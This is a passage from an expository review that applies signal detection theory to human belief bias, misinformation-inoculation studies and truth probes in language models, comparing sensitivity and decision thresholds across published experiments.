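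This inference depends on the assumption that people adapt their threshold to the arguments they are shown. Someone with a fixed threshold for how strong an argument must be to count as valid would accept believable arguments more often under either explanation.

Their model also adds a second step for confidence ratings. Because people first answer "valid" or "invalid" and then rate their confidence, the rating in the model depends on a noisy memory of the original evidence, possibly with more evidence added in between. Stephens and colleagues introduced this second step to explain a kink in the published ROCs at the point where "valid" and "invalid" answers meet.

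### A reanalysis of 22 experiments

Trippas and colleagues suspected that averaging had misled both sides. Suppose two people each have a d' of 1, but one has a strict threshold and the other a lenient one. The first has a hit rate of .31 and a false-alarm rate of .07, and the second has rates of .84 and .50. The average rates, .57 and .28, give a d' of only 0.76.

Mixing easy and hard items causes a different distortion. If half of the valid arguments have a d' of 3 and the other half a d' of 1, the z-ROC slope falls to about 0.76. The combined ROC then looks as if valid arguments vary 1.32 times as much as invalid ones, even though the spread is the same within each group. A test set that mixes famous truths with obscure ones could lower a probe's slope in the same way, so a slope below 1 may come from the choice of items.

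To avoid these effects, Trippas and colleagues fitted a hierarchical model, which estimates differences between people, argument forms and studies along with the overall averages. They applied it to 22 studies in which 993 participants judged both believable and unbelievable syllogisms on a six-point confidence scale. Sensitivity, measured with a version of d' that allows for unequal spread, was 0.62 for believable conclusions (95% interval 0.46 to 0.78) and 0.67 for unbelievable ones (0.52 to 0.83). The Bayes factor, which compares how well two hypotheses predict the data, favoured a negligible difference by about 7 to 1, though the intervals are wide enough to allow a small one.

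The estimated spread of valid arguments was 1.06 times that of invalid ones for believable conclusions and 1.09 times for unbelievable ones, and neither ratio clearly differed from 1. When Trippas and colleagues ignored differences between people and between argument forms, the ratio for unbelievable conclusions rose to 1.21 and its interval excluded 1. Both estimates of sensitivity fell below 0.5. So at least part of the unequal spread in earlier work probably came from averaging over these differences.

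They then tested the equal-spread assumption without confidence ratings. On each of 24 trials, 125 people saw two, three or four abstract syllogisms side by side and tried to pick either the only valid one or the only invalid one. If the ROC is symmetrical, as equal spread implies, people should do equally well at both tasks. With two, three and four options, the estimated probability of a correct choice was .64, .43 and .38 for the valid syllogism, and .60, .43 and .34 for the invalid one. The Bayes factor favoured no difference between the tasks by about 70 to 1. This supports using d' for judgements of abstract syllogisms, but the experiment did not test the effect of believability.

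People differed in a way that the overall average doesn't show. In the largest of the 22 studies, 182 participants had also taken the Cognitive Reflection Test, which has three puzzles with tempting wrong answers. One asks how long 5 workers need to make 5 widgets if 100 workers make 100 widgets in 100 days. The right answer is 100 days, because each worker takes 100 days to make one widget, but the answer that comes to mind is 5.

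Trippas and colleagues classed the 111 people who solved at least one puzzle as analytic and the 71 who solved none as intuitive. The analytic group had a d' of 1.38 for unbelievable conclusions and 0.91 for believable ones, while the intuitive group had 0.49 and 0.55. Trippas and colleagues suggest that opposite effects in different people could cancel out in an average. The evidence for an opposite effect is weak, since the intuitive group's two intervals overlap heavily, but averaging would also dilute an effect present in only one group. Averaging over many language models, or over many topics for one probe, could hide an interaction in the same way.

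Although their main result agrees with that of Dube and colleagues, Trippas and colleagues don't call belief bias a shift in threshold, because a shift in both strength distributions would produce the same data. They claim only that believability has no general effect on how well people tell valid arguments from invalid ones.

### Illusions, response times and confidence

Visual illusions are a useful check on the common reading of c as a decision strategy, because good independent evidence shows that they change what people see. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, a line looks longer if the tails at its ends point outwards than if they point inwards. Witt and colleagues simulated ten observers who judged whether a line was long (7 cm) or short (5 cm). The perceived lengths varied with a standard deviation of 1.2 cm. Outward tails raised the average perceived length by 13%, and inward tails lowered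 it by 13%. The simulated illusion changed c but did not change d', even though the observers' decision threshold stayed at 6 cm throughout.

An illusion leaves d' unchanged only if it changes the perceived length of both lines by the same amount. If outward tails add 0.78 cm (13% of the average length) to every line and inward tails subtract the same amount, d' is 1.67 in both conditions, while c is −0.65 with outward tails and +0.65 with inward tails. If each line instead changes by 13% of its own length, the long line changes more than the short one, and d' is 1.88 with outward tails and 1.45 with inward tails. A perceptual effect can therefore appear in c alone or in both measures. Colorado State University's *Demos and Code* lists code for a 2016 erratum to the paper but doesn't describe the correction. The general argument follows from the algebra of the model and doesn't depend on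 the simulation.

Witt and colleagues also discuss real data on an illusion in which one flash of light looks like two when two beeps accompany it. Earlier researchers found a lower d' with two beeps than with silence and took this as evidence of a perceptual effect. Witt and colleagues compared two beeps with one beep and estimated that d' hardly differed (0.73 and 0.83) but that the bias measure was very different. A researcher who believed that only d' reflects perception would call the illusion perceptual after the first comparison and a response bias after the second.

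Some psychologists hoped to use response times or confidence to distinguish perceptual effects from cognitive ones in such cases. One proposal relies on the drift-diffusion model, in which evidence accumulates from a starting point until it reaches a boundary for one of the answers. A change in the rate of accumulation would indicate a perceptual effect, and a change in the starting point would indicate a cognitive one. Another proposal is to find the stimulus at which people are slowest and least confident. If a manipulation changes which stimulus that is, it has supposedly changed perception.

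In *Signatures proposed to index perceptual effects emerge in a purely cognitive task*, Chen and Rahnev tested both proposals using a task in which perception could play no part. Their 85 participants saw a whole number on a screen and judged which of two bell curves it came from. The curves had means of 120 and 140, and both had a standard deviation of 20. Before each number, a cue indicated that one curve was three times as likely as the other, that correctly choosing one curve would earn a larger reward, or that neither curve was favoured.

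Probability cues had a strong effect. In the experiment that used both kinds of cue, people chose the higher curve on 78% of trials when the probability cue favoured it and on 23% when the cue favoured the other curve. An ideal observer would have shifted its choices more, to 89% and 11%. Reward cues had a weaker effect, with corresponding rates of 60% and 42%.

No one thinks such a cue makes 138 look like a different number, yet both kinds of cue changed the rate of evidence accumulation and moved the point of lowest confidence and slowest response, which are the proposed signs of a perceptual effect. Chen and Rahnev conclude that neither sign is enough on its own to show a perceptual effect. Combinations of measures may do better, and they cite Sánchez-Fuenzalida and colleagues (2022), who found drift-diffusion models informative even though no single parameter corresponded to one type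 of effect. The result is a reason for caution about Witthoft and colleagues' study of happy and sad faces, which used response times to separate changes in evidence from changes in decisions.

### Does fake-news training improve discernment?

The same question arises with real claims in research on misinformation. In the browser game *Bad News*, the player acts as a fake news producer and learns six techniques, such as impersonating people and spreading conspiracy theories. Its designers hope that exposure to these techniques will protect players from them later. *Go Viral!* is a similar but shorter game about COVID-19.

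Roozenbeek and van der Linden (2019) asked players to rate the reliability of three false and two true headlines before and after playing *Bad News*. Ratings of the false headlines fell, while ratings of the true ones barely changed. Better discernment could explain this, but so could a stricter threshold, which can lower belief in falsehoods more than belief in truths. If d' is 2 and c rises from −0.5 to 0, the share of false headlines that a player believes falls from 31% to 16%, and the share of true ones falls from 93% to 84%. The difference between the two shares grows although sensitivity hasn't changed. Higham, Modirrousta-Galian and Seabrooke object to the use of differences in ratings in *Mean rating difference scores are poor measures of discernment*, much as Dube and colleagues objected to raw differences in acceptance rates.

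Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023), in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, recalculated the results of five papers on the two games. They computed each person's AUROC from the seven-point ratings, along with a bias measure from −1 to +1, where a positive value means a tendency to rate news as false. The table shows some of their average results from before and after the game.

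| Group | AUROC before | AUROC after | Bias before | Bias after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Bad News*, 13,564 online players | .88 | .91 | −.09 | .04 |
| *Bad News*, 96 players | .73 | .75 | .07 | .24 |
| *Tetris*, 102 players (control for the 96) | .70 | .71 | .03 | .07 |
| *Bad News*, 58 players | .88 | .88 | −.16 | .14 |
| *Go Viral!*, 151 players | .86 | .89 | .05 | .21 |
| *Tetris*, 235 players (control for the 151) | .84 | .86 | .08 | .11 |

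The bias changed much more consistently than the AUROC. The AUROC rose after *Go Viral!*, but almost as much after *Tetris*, which teaches nothing about news. In the large online sample, the true headlines had received wide media coverage, while the researchers had made up the false ones. Players already rated the true headlines close to the top of the scale, which makes the small improvement hard to interpret. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham concluded that the games make people more sceptical of all news. They also noted that a change in their bias measure could come from a new threshold or from a change in how believable all headlines seem.

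In *Mixed News about the Bad News Game* (Graham, Skov and colleagues, 2023), four teams of psychology students each repeated an earlier study of *Bad News* with updated tweets, 24 false and 8 true. The earlier study had used only three true tweets. The four experiments had 353 participants in total. Playing the game lowered belief in false tweets by 0.58 standard deviations and in true tweets by 0.51. Compared with playing *Tetris*, playing *Bad News* made people more sceptical but had no detectable effect on the AUROC.

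Iyengar and colleagues' (2023) study of 1,002 people in India was an exception. The later ROC analysis found a moderate improvement in discrimination after *Bad News*. But everyone had seen the same set of headlines before the game and another set afterwards, and the second set may have been easier. Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2025), in *Re-examining the bad news game*, gave the same headlines to 150 Indian participants and swapped the two sets for about half of them. The average AUROC was .73 before the game and .72 after it, and bias didn't change significantly either.

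That result doesn't show that easier headlines caused the original improvement, because the participants who saw the sets in the original order didn't improve either. Seabrooke and colleagues also used the original number of headlines, two true and six false in each set. A participant's AUROC was therefore computed from 12 true-false pairs, and one odd true headline could affect six of them.

Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2025), in *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*, reached the opposite conclusion from 33 experiments with 37,025 participants. They found that games and videos of this kind consistently improve discrimination and don't make people more sceptical overall. Their collection is much larger and covers more kinds of training, which may explain some of the disagreement, though they found the improvement for games too. Van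 der Linden, who helped to develop *Bad News*, co-wrote the meta-analysis, while Higham co-wrote both the reanalysis of five papers and the study with 150 Indian participants. Both sides use signal detection theory, so its measures alone haven't settled the question, which also depends on which experiments researchers include and whether their headlines test discernment fairly.

When people judge partisan news, whether a claim fits their views plays a role similar to believability. *Susceptibility to misinformation as a signal detection problem* (Gawronski, Ng and colleagues, 2026) separates three influences on these judgements: the ability to tell true from false, a general tendency to accept claims, and a tendency to accept claims that fit one's own views. Measuring the third requires both true and false claims on each side of an issue. If all the true claims favoured one party, its supporters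 would seem better at telling true from false just by agreeing with their own side.

### What carries over to truth probes

The crossed design carries over most directly, but it is harder to build for facts than for syllogisms. Evans and colleagues could use the same conclusion in a valid and an invalid argument, because validity depends on how the conclusion relates to the premises. A factual statement has one truth value, so making a true statement false requires changing its words. The two versions may then differ in familiarity or likelihood, so the researcher has to measure both and match the statements on them.

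Full ROCs can also be used with probes. A probe's continuous scores let a researcher draw a separate curve for each topic and level of plausibility. If the curves are symmetrical within these groups but the pooled curve is not, the mixture of items probably caused the asymmetry.

Researchers have long debated whether believability changes people's threshold for accepting an argument or how strong the argument seems to them. This ambiguity mostly disappears for a probe with fixed weights, because its scores and threshold are recorded.

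Human participants know what the experimenter wants. For example, Stephens and colleagues told participants to assume that the premises were true and to judge whether the conclusion followed. Belief bias is a departure from that task, and researchers can try to reduce it with clearer instructions or rewards. A probe is only trained to fit its labels. If plausibility predicts those labels well, a probe that relies on plausibility has been fitted successfully, and correcting it requires different training data. An instruction in the prompt can change the probe's input activations but not its weights.

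## Experiments on thresholds and stated base rates in language models

Truth probes often classify statements more accurately than the language model's own answers do. In *Cognitive Dissonance*, Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) measured this gap in GPT-J, an older open model, on CREAK, a dataset of true and false claims. The model's answers were right 50.4% of the time, about chance, while a probe on its activations was right 71.0% of the time. Liu and colleagues attributed much of the probe's advantage to better calibration on uncertain answers, whereas earlier researchers had compared such gaps to lying. CREAK was the only dataset on which they found many cases where the probe was confidently right and the model's answer was confidently wrong, and the probe also made many errors of its own there.

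An accuracy near 50% can come from a score that doesn't separate true claims from false ones, or from a threshold with nearly all the scores on one side. Signal detection theory is most useful in this situation, and it is easy to apply to language models because they assign a probability to every possible answer word. These probabilities provide a continuous score even when the answers never vary.

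### A model that always answered YES

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, asked models to answer YES or NO to whether a conclusion follows from the premises of a logical argument. The test set had 600 arguments, made by writing out 30 argument structures for 20 topics each. Each argument appeared once with its valid conclusion and once with a foil, an invalid conclusion that differs from the valid one by a single edit. Most foils (527) reverse a claim, for example by adding "not". Another 46 replace one thing with another from the premises, and 27 swap parts of the conclusion. For example, if the valid conclusion is that the application builds and the module passes its tests, a swapped foil would be that the module builds and the application passes its tests.

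Qwen3-0.6B, an open model with 0.6 billion parameters, answered YES to all 1,200 items. It also answered YES to 503 more foils that Villuri and colleagues generated by fixed rules. Reversing the order of the two options in the prompt made no difference. On the 1,200 items, its accuracy was 50%, and its hit rate and false-alarm rate were both 1. The usual correction for extreme rates gives a d' of 0 and a c of about −3.1. Someone who saw only the answers would infer that the model couldn't tell valid conclusions from invalid ones.

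The model's output scores lead to a different conclusion. Villuri and colleagues computed the logit margin, which is the score for YES minus the score for NO. Valid conclusions usually had a larger margin than foils, with an AUROC of .887. But the average margin was 4.6 standard deviations above zero, the point where the answer switches to NO. In a bell curve, only about two values in a million fall that far below the mean, so the model answered YES even to the foils with the smallest margins. Estimating d' from yes-or-no answers requires a threshold within the range of the scores.

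To correct the answers, Villuri and colleagues fitted one new threshold for the margin. They chose it using 29 of the argument structures, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for every structure. Accuracy rose from 50% to 81.0%. The equal-width model predicts nearly the same accuracy, since an AUROC of .887 corresponds to a d' of 1.71, and the best threshold then classifies Φ(1.71/2), or 80%, of a balanced test set correctly. The fitted threshold was therefore almost as accurate as any threshold on the margin could be.

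A probe that Villuri and colleagues trained on layer 18 activations did better still, with an AUROC of .964 and an accuracy of 89.8%. They again tested each structure with a probe that had not seen it. The misplaced threshold accounts for 31 of the roughly 40 percentage points between the model's answers and the probe. The other 9 reflect information that the probe could extract from the activations but that was less clear in the logit margin.

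Putting the threshold at the median margin worked equally well, with 81.0% accuracy, and required no labels, but it does require knowing that half the conclusions are valid. If 80% were valid, a threshold at the median would still label half of all conclusions invalid, misclassifying at least 30%. Another method estimates the model's bias from prompts that contain a placeholder instead of a real problem. It raised accuracy to only 55.9%, and the estimate depended heavily on the choice of placeholder.

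Adding four worked examples to the prompt had almost the same effect as fitting the threshold. The average margin dropped from 4.64 standard deviations above zero to 0.01, and accuracy reached 81.9%, but the AUROC rose only from .880 to .893. The examples seem to have worked mainly by shifting the margins relative to the threshold. They also reordered some items, since the rank correlation between the margins with and without examples was .79. Letting the model write out its reasoning raised accuracy to 90.2%, which no threshold on the original margins could achieve.

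### Larger models and other prompts

Villuri and colleagues repeated the test on two larger Qwen3 models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters.

| | 0.6B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of free answers | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy when only YES or NO is possible | 50.0% | 92.3% | 94.3% |
| AUROC of the logit margin | .887 | .979 | .980 |
| AUROC of the probe | .964 | .989 | .989 |
| Accuracy with a fitted threshold on the margin | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |

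The 4B model's threshold was already in the right place, so fitting a new one gained almost nothing. The 8B model's free answers were less accurate than the 4B model's because of their format, not because of the model's sensitivity or criterion. In 113 of its 1,200 answers the model used neither YES nor NO, and Villuri and colleagues counted these as wrong. Among the remaining answers, 93.7% were correct.

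The probe's advantage over the logit margin shrank from .076 in the smallest model to .008 in the largest. Villuri and colleagues conclude that most of what other researchers call hidden knowledge is already present in a model's output scores. Researchers who report a probe's advantage over a model's answers should therefore also report the AUROC of the logit margin. Without it, a misplaced threshold can look like hidden knowledge.

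They then varied the prompt across five models, using three phrasings, four pairs of answer labels and both orders of the options. Across the 90 of 120 combinations whose labels were meaningful words such as YES and NO, accuracy fell steadily as the average margin moved away from zero in either direction (Spearman correlation −.93). Accuracy was at chance once the average was more than about two standard deviations from zero.

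Part of this correlation is inevitable, because a balanced test set always gives 50% accuracy when every score is on the same side of the threshold. But accuracy also varied two to eight times as much as AUROC across prompts within each model, so when a new wording lowers a model's accuracy on such a task, the most likely explanation is a shift in the scores relative to the threshold. A threshold fitted for one phrasing doesn't carry over reliably to others. It gave 77% to 83% accuracy on phrasings with a similar offset, but only 63% to 75% where the offsets differed by two standard deviations.

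The other 30 combinations used arbitrary letters, such as "B" for a conclusion that follows and "A" for one that doesn't. With one order of the options, the 4B model's margin had an AUROC of .03, so the model favoured the letter for "follows" more strongly on almost every foil than on almost every valid conclusion. Fitting a threshold left accuracy at about 50%, as expected when a score ranks the items backwards. Swapping the meanings of the two letters would raise the AUROC to .97, but that reverses the score instead of moving the threshold. Villuri and colleagues attribute the reversal to the model's failure to connect its verdict with an arbitrary letter.

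### Stated base rates

If signal detection theory describes a model's answers well, telling the model how common each class is should change the criterion c but not the sensitivity d'. Laubrock tested this with six open base models of 4 to 12 billion parameters and their post-trained versions. The models judged whether German texts came from a person or an AI, and the prompt stated that about 20%, 50% or 80% of the texts in the study were AI-generated. The score was the log-probability of the answer "AI" minus that of the answer "human".

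Raising the stated share from 20% to 80% moved c towards "AI" in 48 of 72 comparisons. In the other 24, the model gave nearly every text the same answer at both shares, so a change in c could not be measured. Across all 72, the average change in c was 1.19. The average change in d' was 0.14, with no consistent direction, although the confidence interval excluded zero in 28 comparisons. In 14 comparisons, the answers varied enough under every prompt that they did not limit how far c could change. Of these, c changed reliably in all 14 and d' in only 3.

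So the theory holds approximately, but small differences in d' between prompts shouldn't be taken as differences in what a model can discriminate. Reversing the order of the two answer options changed d' by 0.16 on average, and c by 0.78. A model's criterion therefore depends on both the model and the prompt, and a value measured with one prompt may not apply to another.

The size of the adjustment was usually wrong. As calculated earlier, an ideal observer would raise the log-odds of "AI" by 2.77 nats (units of natural logarithm) for every text. The average change of 1.19 in c can't be compared directly with this number, because the ideal change in the threshold is 2.77/d'. That is about 1.4 standard deviations at a d' of 2, but 5.5 at a d' of 0.5. Laubrock therefore measured the shift in log-odds itself:

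| | Average shift per model, in nats |
|---|---|
| Ideal observer | 2.77 |
| Six base models | 0.18 to 1.40 |
| Five of the post-trained models | 3.67 to 10.93 |
| The sixth, OLMo 3 Think | 1.21 |

The base models used the stated share too little, as people typically do in such experiments. Most post-trained models responded too strongly, and the wording affected the size of the response. In the post-trained Gemma 3 4B, the shift was 10.65 nats when the sentence named the share of AI texts first, but 5.61 when it named the share of human texts first. The two sentences contain the same information, so an ideal observer would respond identically to both.

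Post-trained models also give more extreme log-odds in general, which exaggerates the contrast. Measured in standard deviations of the log-odds within a class of texts, the stated share shifted the base models by 0.9 to 3.3 and the post-trained models by 2.0 to 5.3. The shift was nearly the same for every text in the base models but varied considerably between texts in most of the post-trained ones. This variation matters more for d', because it means that stating a base rate does more than change the threshold in those models.

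Laubrock measured how the stated share affected the models' answers about authorship. The experiment doesn't show how a truth probe's scores would change if the prompt stated what share of the statements were true. To find out, researchers would need to score the same statements with a frozen probe under several stated shares, then compare the average score and the AUROC across them.

### Answers that rank statements backwards

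Laubrock also tested truth judgements, using Marks and Tegmark's statements about cities with a negation added, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China." The set had 748 pairs of a true and a false statement. In every base model, a probe at the position where the answer begins separated the two classes perfectly, which with this many pairs corresponds to the maximum measurable d' of 4.54. The models' own answers often didn't:

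| Model | d' of answers, base model | d' of answers after post-training |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.80 | 3.10 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | −0.88 | 4.54 |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | 4.54 | 3.80 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.06 | 3.46 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.97 | 4.54 |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.54 | 4.54 |

The results for the two Gemma base models are hard to interpret because the models put less than a third of their probability on the words "True" and "False". The OLMo 2 and Apertus base models answered "False" almost every time, with c at 2.6 and 3.0. Their answers are nearly as one-sided as those of the small Qwen3 model that always answered YES, but moving the threshold would help them far less. OLMo 2 has a d' of 0.80, so the best threshold would give it an accuracy of about 66%, while the probe classified essentially every statement correctly. For Apertus, no threshold would do better than labelling every statement the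 same way.

Villuri and colleagues' explanation applies less well to these two larger models. A misplaced threshold accounted for most of the gap between answers and probe in their smallest model, but for only a minor part of it here. Base models with 7 and 8 billion parameters also gave almost constant answers to negated statements, so size alone doesn't guarantee a sensible threshold on every task, although Villuri and colleagues describe the large offset as a problem of small models that disappears with size.

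Negation matters here because the model must combine it with a fact. On statements about diverse facts without negation, the OLMo 2 base model's answers had a d' of 1.79, fairly close to the probe's 2.15. On those statements, the model seems to be limited mainly by what it knows, and post-training changed its answers little.

Laubrock copied activations from the fine-tuned versions of OLMo 2 and Apertus into their base versions to find where post-training had improved the answers. On a subset of 300 pairs, copying the middle-layer activations at the positions after the statement raised the d' of OLMo 2's answers from 0.63 to 3.26 and of Apertus's from −0.87 to 4.15. The positions that lead to the answer therefore contained the improvement by the middle layer. At the earlier layer 12 of OLMo 2, copying only the activations of the statement itself transferred 82% of the improvement, while in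 Apertus the statement's activations never transferred more than 23%. This suggests that fine-tuning changed how OLMo 2 represents a negated statement as well as how it produces an answer.

Judgements of authorship showed a similar gap between probes and answers, but post-training made it worse on average. Laubrock's probes had a median d' of 1.35 on 300 short chat messages, 2.66 on 103 segments of newspaper articles and 3.70 on 238 textbook summaries. The models' answers were often near or below chance. For example, Gemma 3 12B ranked the chat messages backwards, and Qwen3 8B had a d' of −1.01 on the newspaper segments after post-training. Across the six model families, post-training lowered the answers' d' by an average of 0.34 when the prompt stayed the same.

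Labelled examples in the prompt helped much less in the authorship task than in the logic task. With 16 examples, d' rose reliably for 8 of 11 models on the chat messages and for 4 of 6 on the textbook summaries, but the post-trained versions of Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3 8B stayed below chance on the chat messages. Villuri and colleagues' four examples mainly had to correct a threshold, while the examples in the authorship task also had to change which features of a text the models treated as signs of AI writing.

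### Temperature and steering

A language model's temperature controls how often it picks less probable words. Cacioli asked whether raising the temperature acts like changing the payoffs in a human experiment, which shifts the criterion but not sensitivity. Three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters answered 8,000 factual questions at each of seven temperatures, for a total of 168,000 trials. The score was again the log-probability of the model's own answer, and the two classes were right and wrong answers.

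Both the AUROC and c rose with temperature, the AUROC by between .071 and .146 in all six combinations of model and question set. A higher AUROC did not mean more accurate answers: on trivia questions, the Llama 3 8B base model's AUROC increased from .751 at the lowest temperature to .857 at the highest, while its accuracy fell from 59.2% to 33.6%.

Cacioli's explanation is that temperature changes the model's answers, and therefore which items are in each class. At a high temperature, a model more often produces improbable wrong answers, which a score based on probability identifies easily. The AUROC can therefore rise without the model knowing more, just as it would if someone added easy falsehoods to a test set. A truth probe applied to a fixed list of statements doesn't have this problem, because sampling temperature affects neither the statements nor the activations that the probe reads.

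Psychologists call judging the truth of a statement a Type 1 task and judging the correctness of one's own answer a Type 2 task. Results from Type 2 tasks don't automatically apply to Type 1 tasks. In *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, Cacioli (2026) corrected an earlier analysis that didn't separate the two. It compared the sensitivity of a model's confidence with the model's d' on the questions themselves, but free-form questions don't involve a choice between two alternatives, so they have no such Type 1 d'. The earlier analysis calculated both numbers from the same table of correctness and confidence, which forced their ratio to be near 1.

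The evidence variable is also a problem, because an answer's log-probability reflects its fluency as well as its correctness. Cacioli scored correct answers from the question set against each model's own wrong answers, and sensitivity was about 0 in most conditions. With random wrong answers instead, it was between 1.7 and 3.4. The correct answers were the same in both tests, so the difference came entirely from the choice of wrong answers. The automatic scoring also marked about 30% of correct answers as wrong in a sample that a person checked, so the absolute values are less reliable than the comparisons between temperatures.

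Cacioli's conservative prompt, which told models to be cautious, moved the criterion c by at most 0.11 and also lowered sensitivity by 0.11 to 0.25. Stating a base rate moved c much more in Laubrock's experiment, perhaps because it gives the model a specific number to use. The two studies used different tasks and models, so the comparison is only suggestive.

Steering, which means adding a fixed vector to a model's activations while it runs, can come closer to moving only the criterion. Dong and colleagues derived a steering direction from a model's own "Yes" and "No" answers. In the test of when to call a software tool, Mistral-Small-24B called one on 37% of examples without steering and 55% with it. The criterion, c, fell from 0.39 to −0.13, and accuracy fell by about 3 percentage points. They considered only steering strengths that kept sensitivity, d', within 25% of its original value,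 so d' stayed roughly stable in this test partly because of how they chose the strength.

Better evidence comes from their next experiment, in which they trained four models to imitate steered copies of themselves. The criterion moved towards action on every external benchmark they scored, while the AUROC changed by no more than .02 on the five benchmarks where they could measure it. By contrast, training on correct answers raised accuracy on their own test by 17 to 24 percentage points and changed both sensitivity and the criterion.

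These models were deciding whether an action was justified, not whether a statement was true, but in both tasks a measured criterion can include a preference for a particular answer word. Dong and colleagues reversed some questions so that "No" meant the model should act. In four of the 16 models they tested this way, the apparent reluctance to act was mostly a preference for the word "No". A model that often answers "False" may likewise favour that word. Asking whether each statement is false, as well as whether it is true, would help to reveal this. A probe's score doesn't involve an answer word, but the activations it reads may contain a related preference if the experimenter takes them from the position where the answer begins.

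Other steering vectors seem to affect sensitivity too. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026) added a direction associated with fear and threat to a model that judged building damage. This lowered c from 1.354 to −0.161, but it also lowered d' from 1.521 to 1.028. The test set had only 65 cases, 37 of them in the severe "Red" class. With the standard correction for extreme rates, the figures match 10 hits and no false alarms before steering, and 28 hits and 10 false alarms afterwards. The d' before steering therefore depends heavily on how the correction treats a false-alarm rate of zero. Both points would also fit on one z-ROC line with a slope of 0.72, so unequal spread could explain the drop in d' without any loss of sensitivity. Steering in the opposite direction lowered d' by 1.628, but it eliminated "Red" answers, so this estimate also depends on the correction. Comparing the AUROC of the model's output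 scores before and after steering would better test whether sensitivity changed.

### What does the score rank?

A well-placed threshold maximizes a score's accuracy but doesn't show what the score measures. The improvement from 50% to 81% shows that the small Qwen3 model's logit margin separated valid conclusions from foils, but the margin may reflect more than logical validity. Most of the foils reverse a claim, which can make a sentence less believable on its own. When Villuri and colleagues removed the premises, a probe still separated many conclusions from foils.

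The uncertainty was greater when they asked models to write their own conclusions and trained probes to predict which ones were correct. For the 4B model, the probe's AUROC on new argument structures was .818, while a classifier that used ten features of the visible text, including length and completeness, reached .947. Wrong conclusions were often fragments or half-finished sentences, so a probe could predict correctness without any information about the logic. Fitting a better threshold to that probe would have raised its accuracy without revealing this possibility.

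Laubrock's negated statements are a clearer example of a score that follows the wrong variable. In the OLMo 2 and Apertus base models, Laubrock trained a probe on simple statements such as "The city of Bokaro is in India" and applied it to negated ones. Its d' was −1.28 in OLMo 2 and −1.43 in Apertus. The probe had probably learned to detect whether the city and country belong together, regardless of the word "not". For simple statements this property exactly matches truth, so only the negated ones reveal the difference. After fine-tuning, the same procedure gave +0.69 in OLMo 2 and +3.05 in Apertus.

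In the authorship task, Laubrock changed what a model's answers depended on by changing its training data. One version of OLMo 2 was trained on about 2,000 correctly labelled judgements of news texts, mixed with ordinary conversations. Its answers had a d' of 4.28 on other news texts from the same source, 2.18 on the newspaper segments and 1.39 on the textbook summaries, but −0.58 on the chat messages. With random labels, the corresponding values were all between −0.21 and 0.13. The correct labels had taught the model to use features that mark AI writing in news but human writing in the chats.

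Laubrock checked this explanation with a probe trained on news texts in the original base model. This probe also ranked the chats backwards, with a d' of −0.44. Its scores for individual messages correlated at .68 with the answers of the model trained on correct labels and at .04 with those of the model trained on random labels.

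## Experiments that hold plausibility constant

A probe whose score mixes truth with plausibility can seem very accurate on a test set where most plausible statements are true. One way to check is to compare true and false items that look equally believable. In the additive model, this leaves only δ, the part of the score that reflects truth. Another way is to remove the information needed to judge truth, such as an argument's premises, and see how well the probe still separates true items from false ones.

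### Likely text and negated statements

Marks and Tegmark wanted to make sure their probes weren't just detecting probable text. They had LLaMA-13B generate 10,000 passages and ended each one with either the token the model considered most likely or the one it ranked 100th. The passages weren't factual claims, so a probe trained to tell the two endings apart could learn to detect likelihood but not truth.

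This probe did well on the Spanish translations, where truth and log-probability correlate at .95. On some other sets it did worse than chance, especially where the correlation is negative, as it is for negated statements about cities (−.63) and negated translations (−.89). After "The city of Paris is not in", for example, LLaMA-2-70B gives "France" a higher probability than any other country, though it would make the statement false.

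Marks and Tegmark conclude that language models represent something relevant to truth beyond the plausibility of text. The negated statements are better evidence for this than the likelihood probe's failures, because that probe was trained on the last token of unfinished passages, and a model might represent the likelihood of a complete statement differently. Any score that followed likelihood alone would tend to rank negated statements backwards, so a probe that works on both plain and negated statements must use something else. The model must already have combined the feature for "this city and country belong together" with the feature for "this sentence contains 'not'". A linear probe couldn't combine them this way itself, because it computes a weighted sum, in which one feature can't reverse the effect of another.

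They also controlled for the base rate of each answer word. When they made a false statement about a city, they chose the wrong country with a probability equal to that country's frequency among the true statements. Statements ending in "China" were therefore no more likely to be true than statements ending in other countries.

Marks and Tegmark's causal test is harder to interpret. They added a probe's direction to the activations of false statements and measured how far the model's preference for "TRUE" moved towards its level for true statements, with 1 meaning all the way. In LLaMA-2-13B, the difference-of-means direction from plain and negated city statements scored .85, and the direction from the likelihood passages scored .70. A likelihood direction shouldn't work so well if the model's answer depends on truth. They suggest it may have worked because the test statements were the plain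 Spanish translations, where likelihood and truth nearly coincide. Repeating the test on negated translations would help to test this explanation.

All their statements are simple and uncontroversial, so the experiments can't separate truth from what people commonly believe.

### Removing the premises

A logical argument allows a cleaner test than a factual statement, because the experimenter can remove the premises without changing the conclusion. Villuri and colleagues did this with the small Qwen3 model that had answered YES to every item. With the premises in the prompt, a probe separated valid conclusions from foils with an AUROC of .962. A probe trained on the activations for the conclusion alone still reached .817. With the premises of a different argument in the prompt, the AUROC was .828, so adding premises makes little difference unless they belong to the argument being tested.

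How well a probe does without the premises depends heavily on the type of foil. On negations, a probe reached an AUROC of .933 without any premises, perhaps because the original arguments rarely end in a negated conclusion. Role swaps, such as changing "A notifies B" to "B notifies A", keep the same words and are much harder to detect without the premises. On these, the AUROC was .915 with the premises and .592 without. The .592 may be little better than chance, since there were only 46 role swaps and its standard error is roughly .05.

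For the whole set, these figures convert to a d' of 2.5 with premises and 1.3 without; for role swaps, 1.9 and 0.3. If the evidence from the premises were independent of the conclusion's plausibility, and the probe combined the two optimally, the squares of their d' values would add. The premises alone would then contribute a d' of about 2.2 on the whole set and 1.9 on role swaps. Independence is an assumption, but the calculation shows that a probe can have a high AUROC without premises and still have a strong signal that depends on them.

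This kind of ablation measures how much information is available without the premises, which may differ from how much of that information the original probe uses. One could check this by grouping items by the conclusion-only probe's score and computing the original probe's AUROC within each group.

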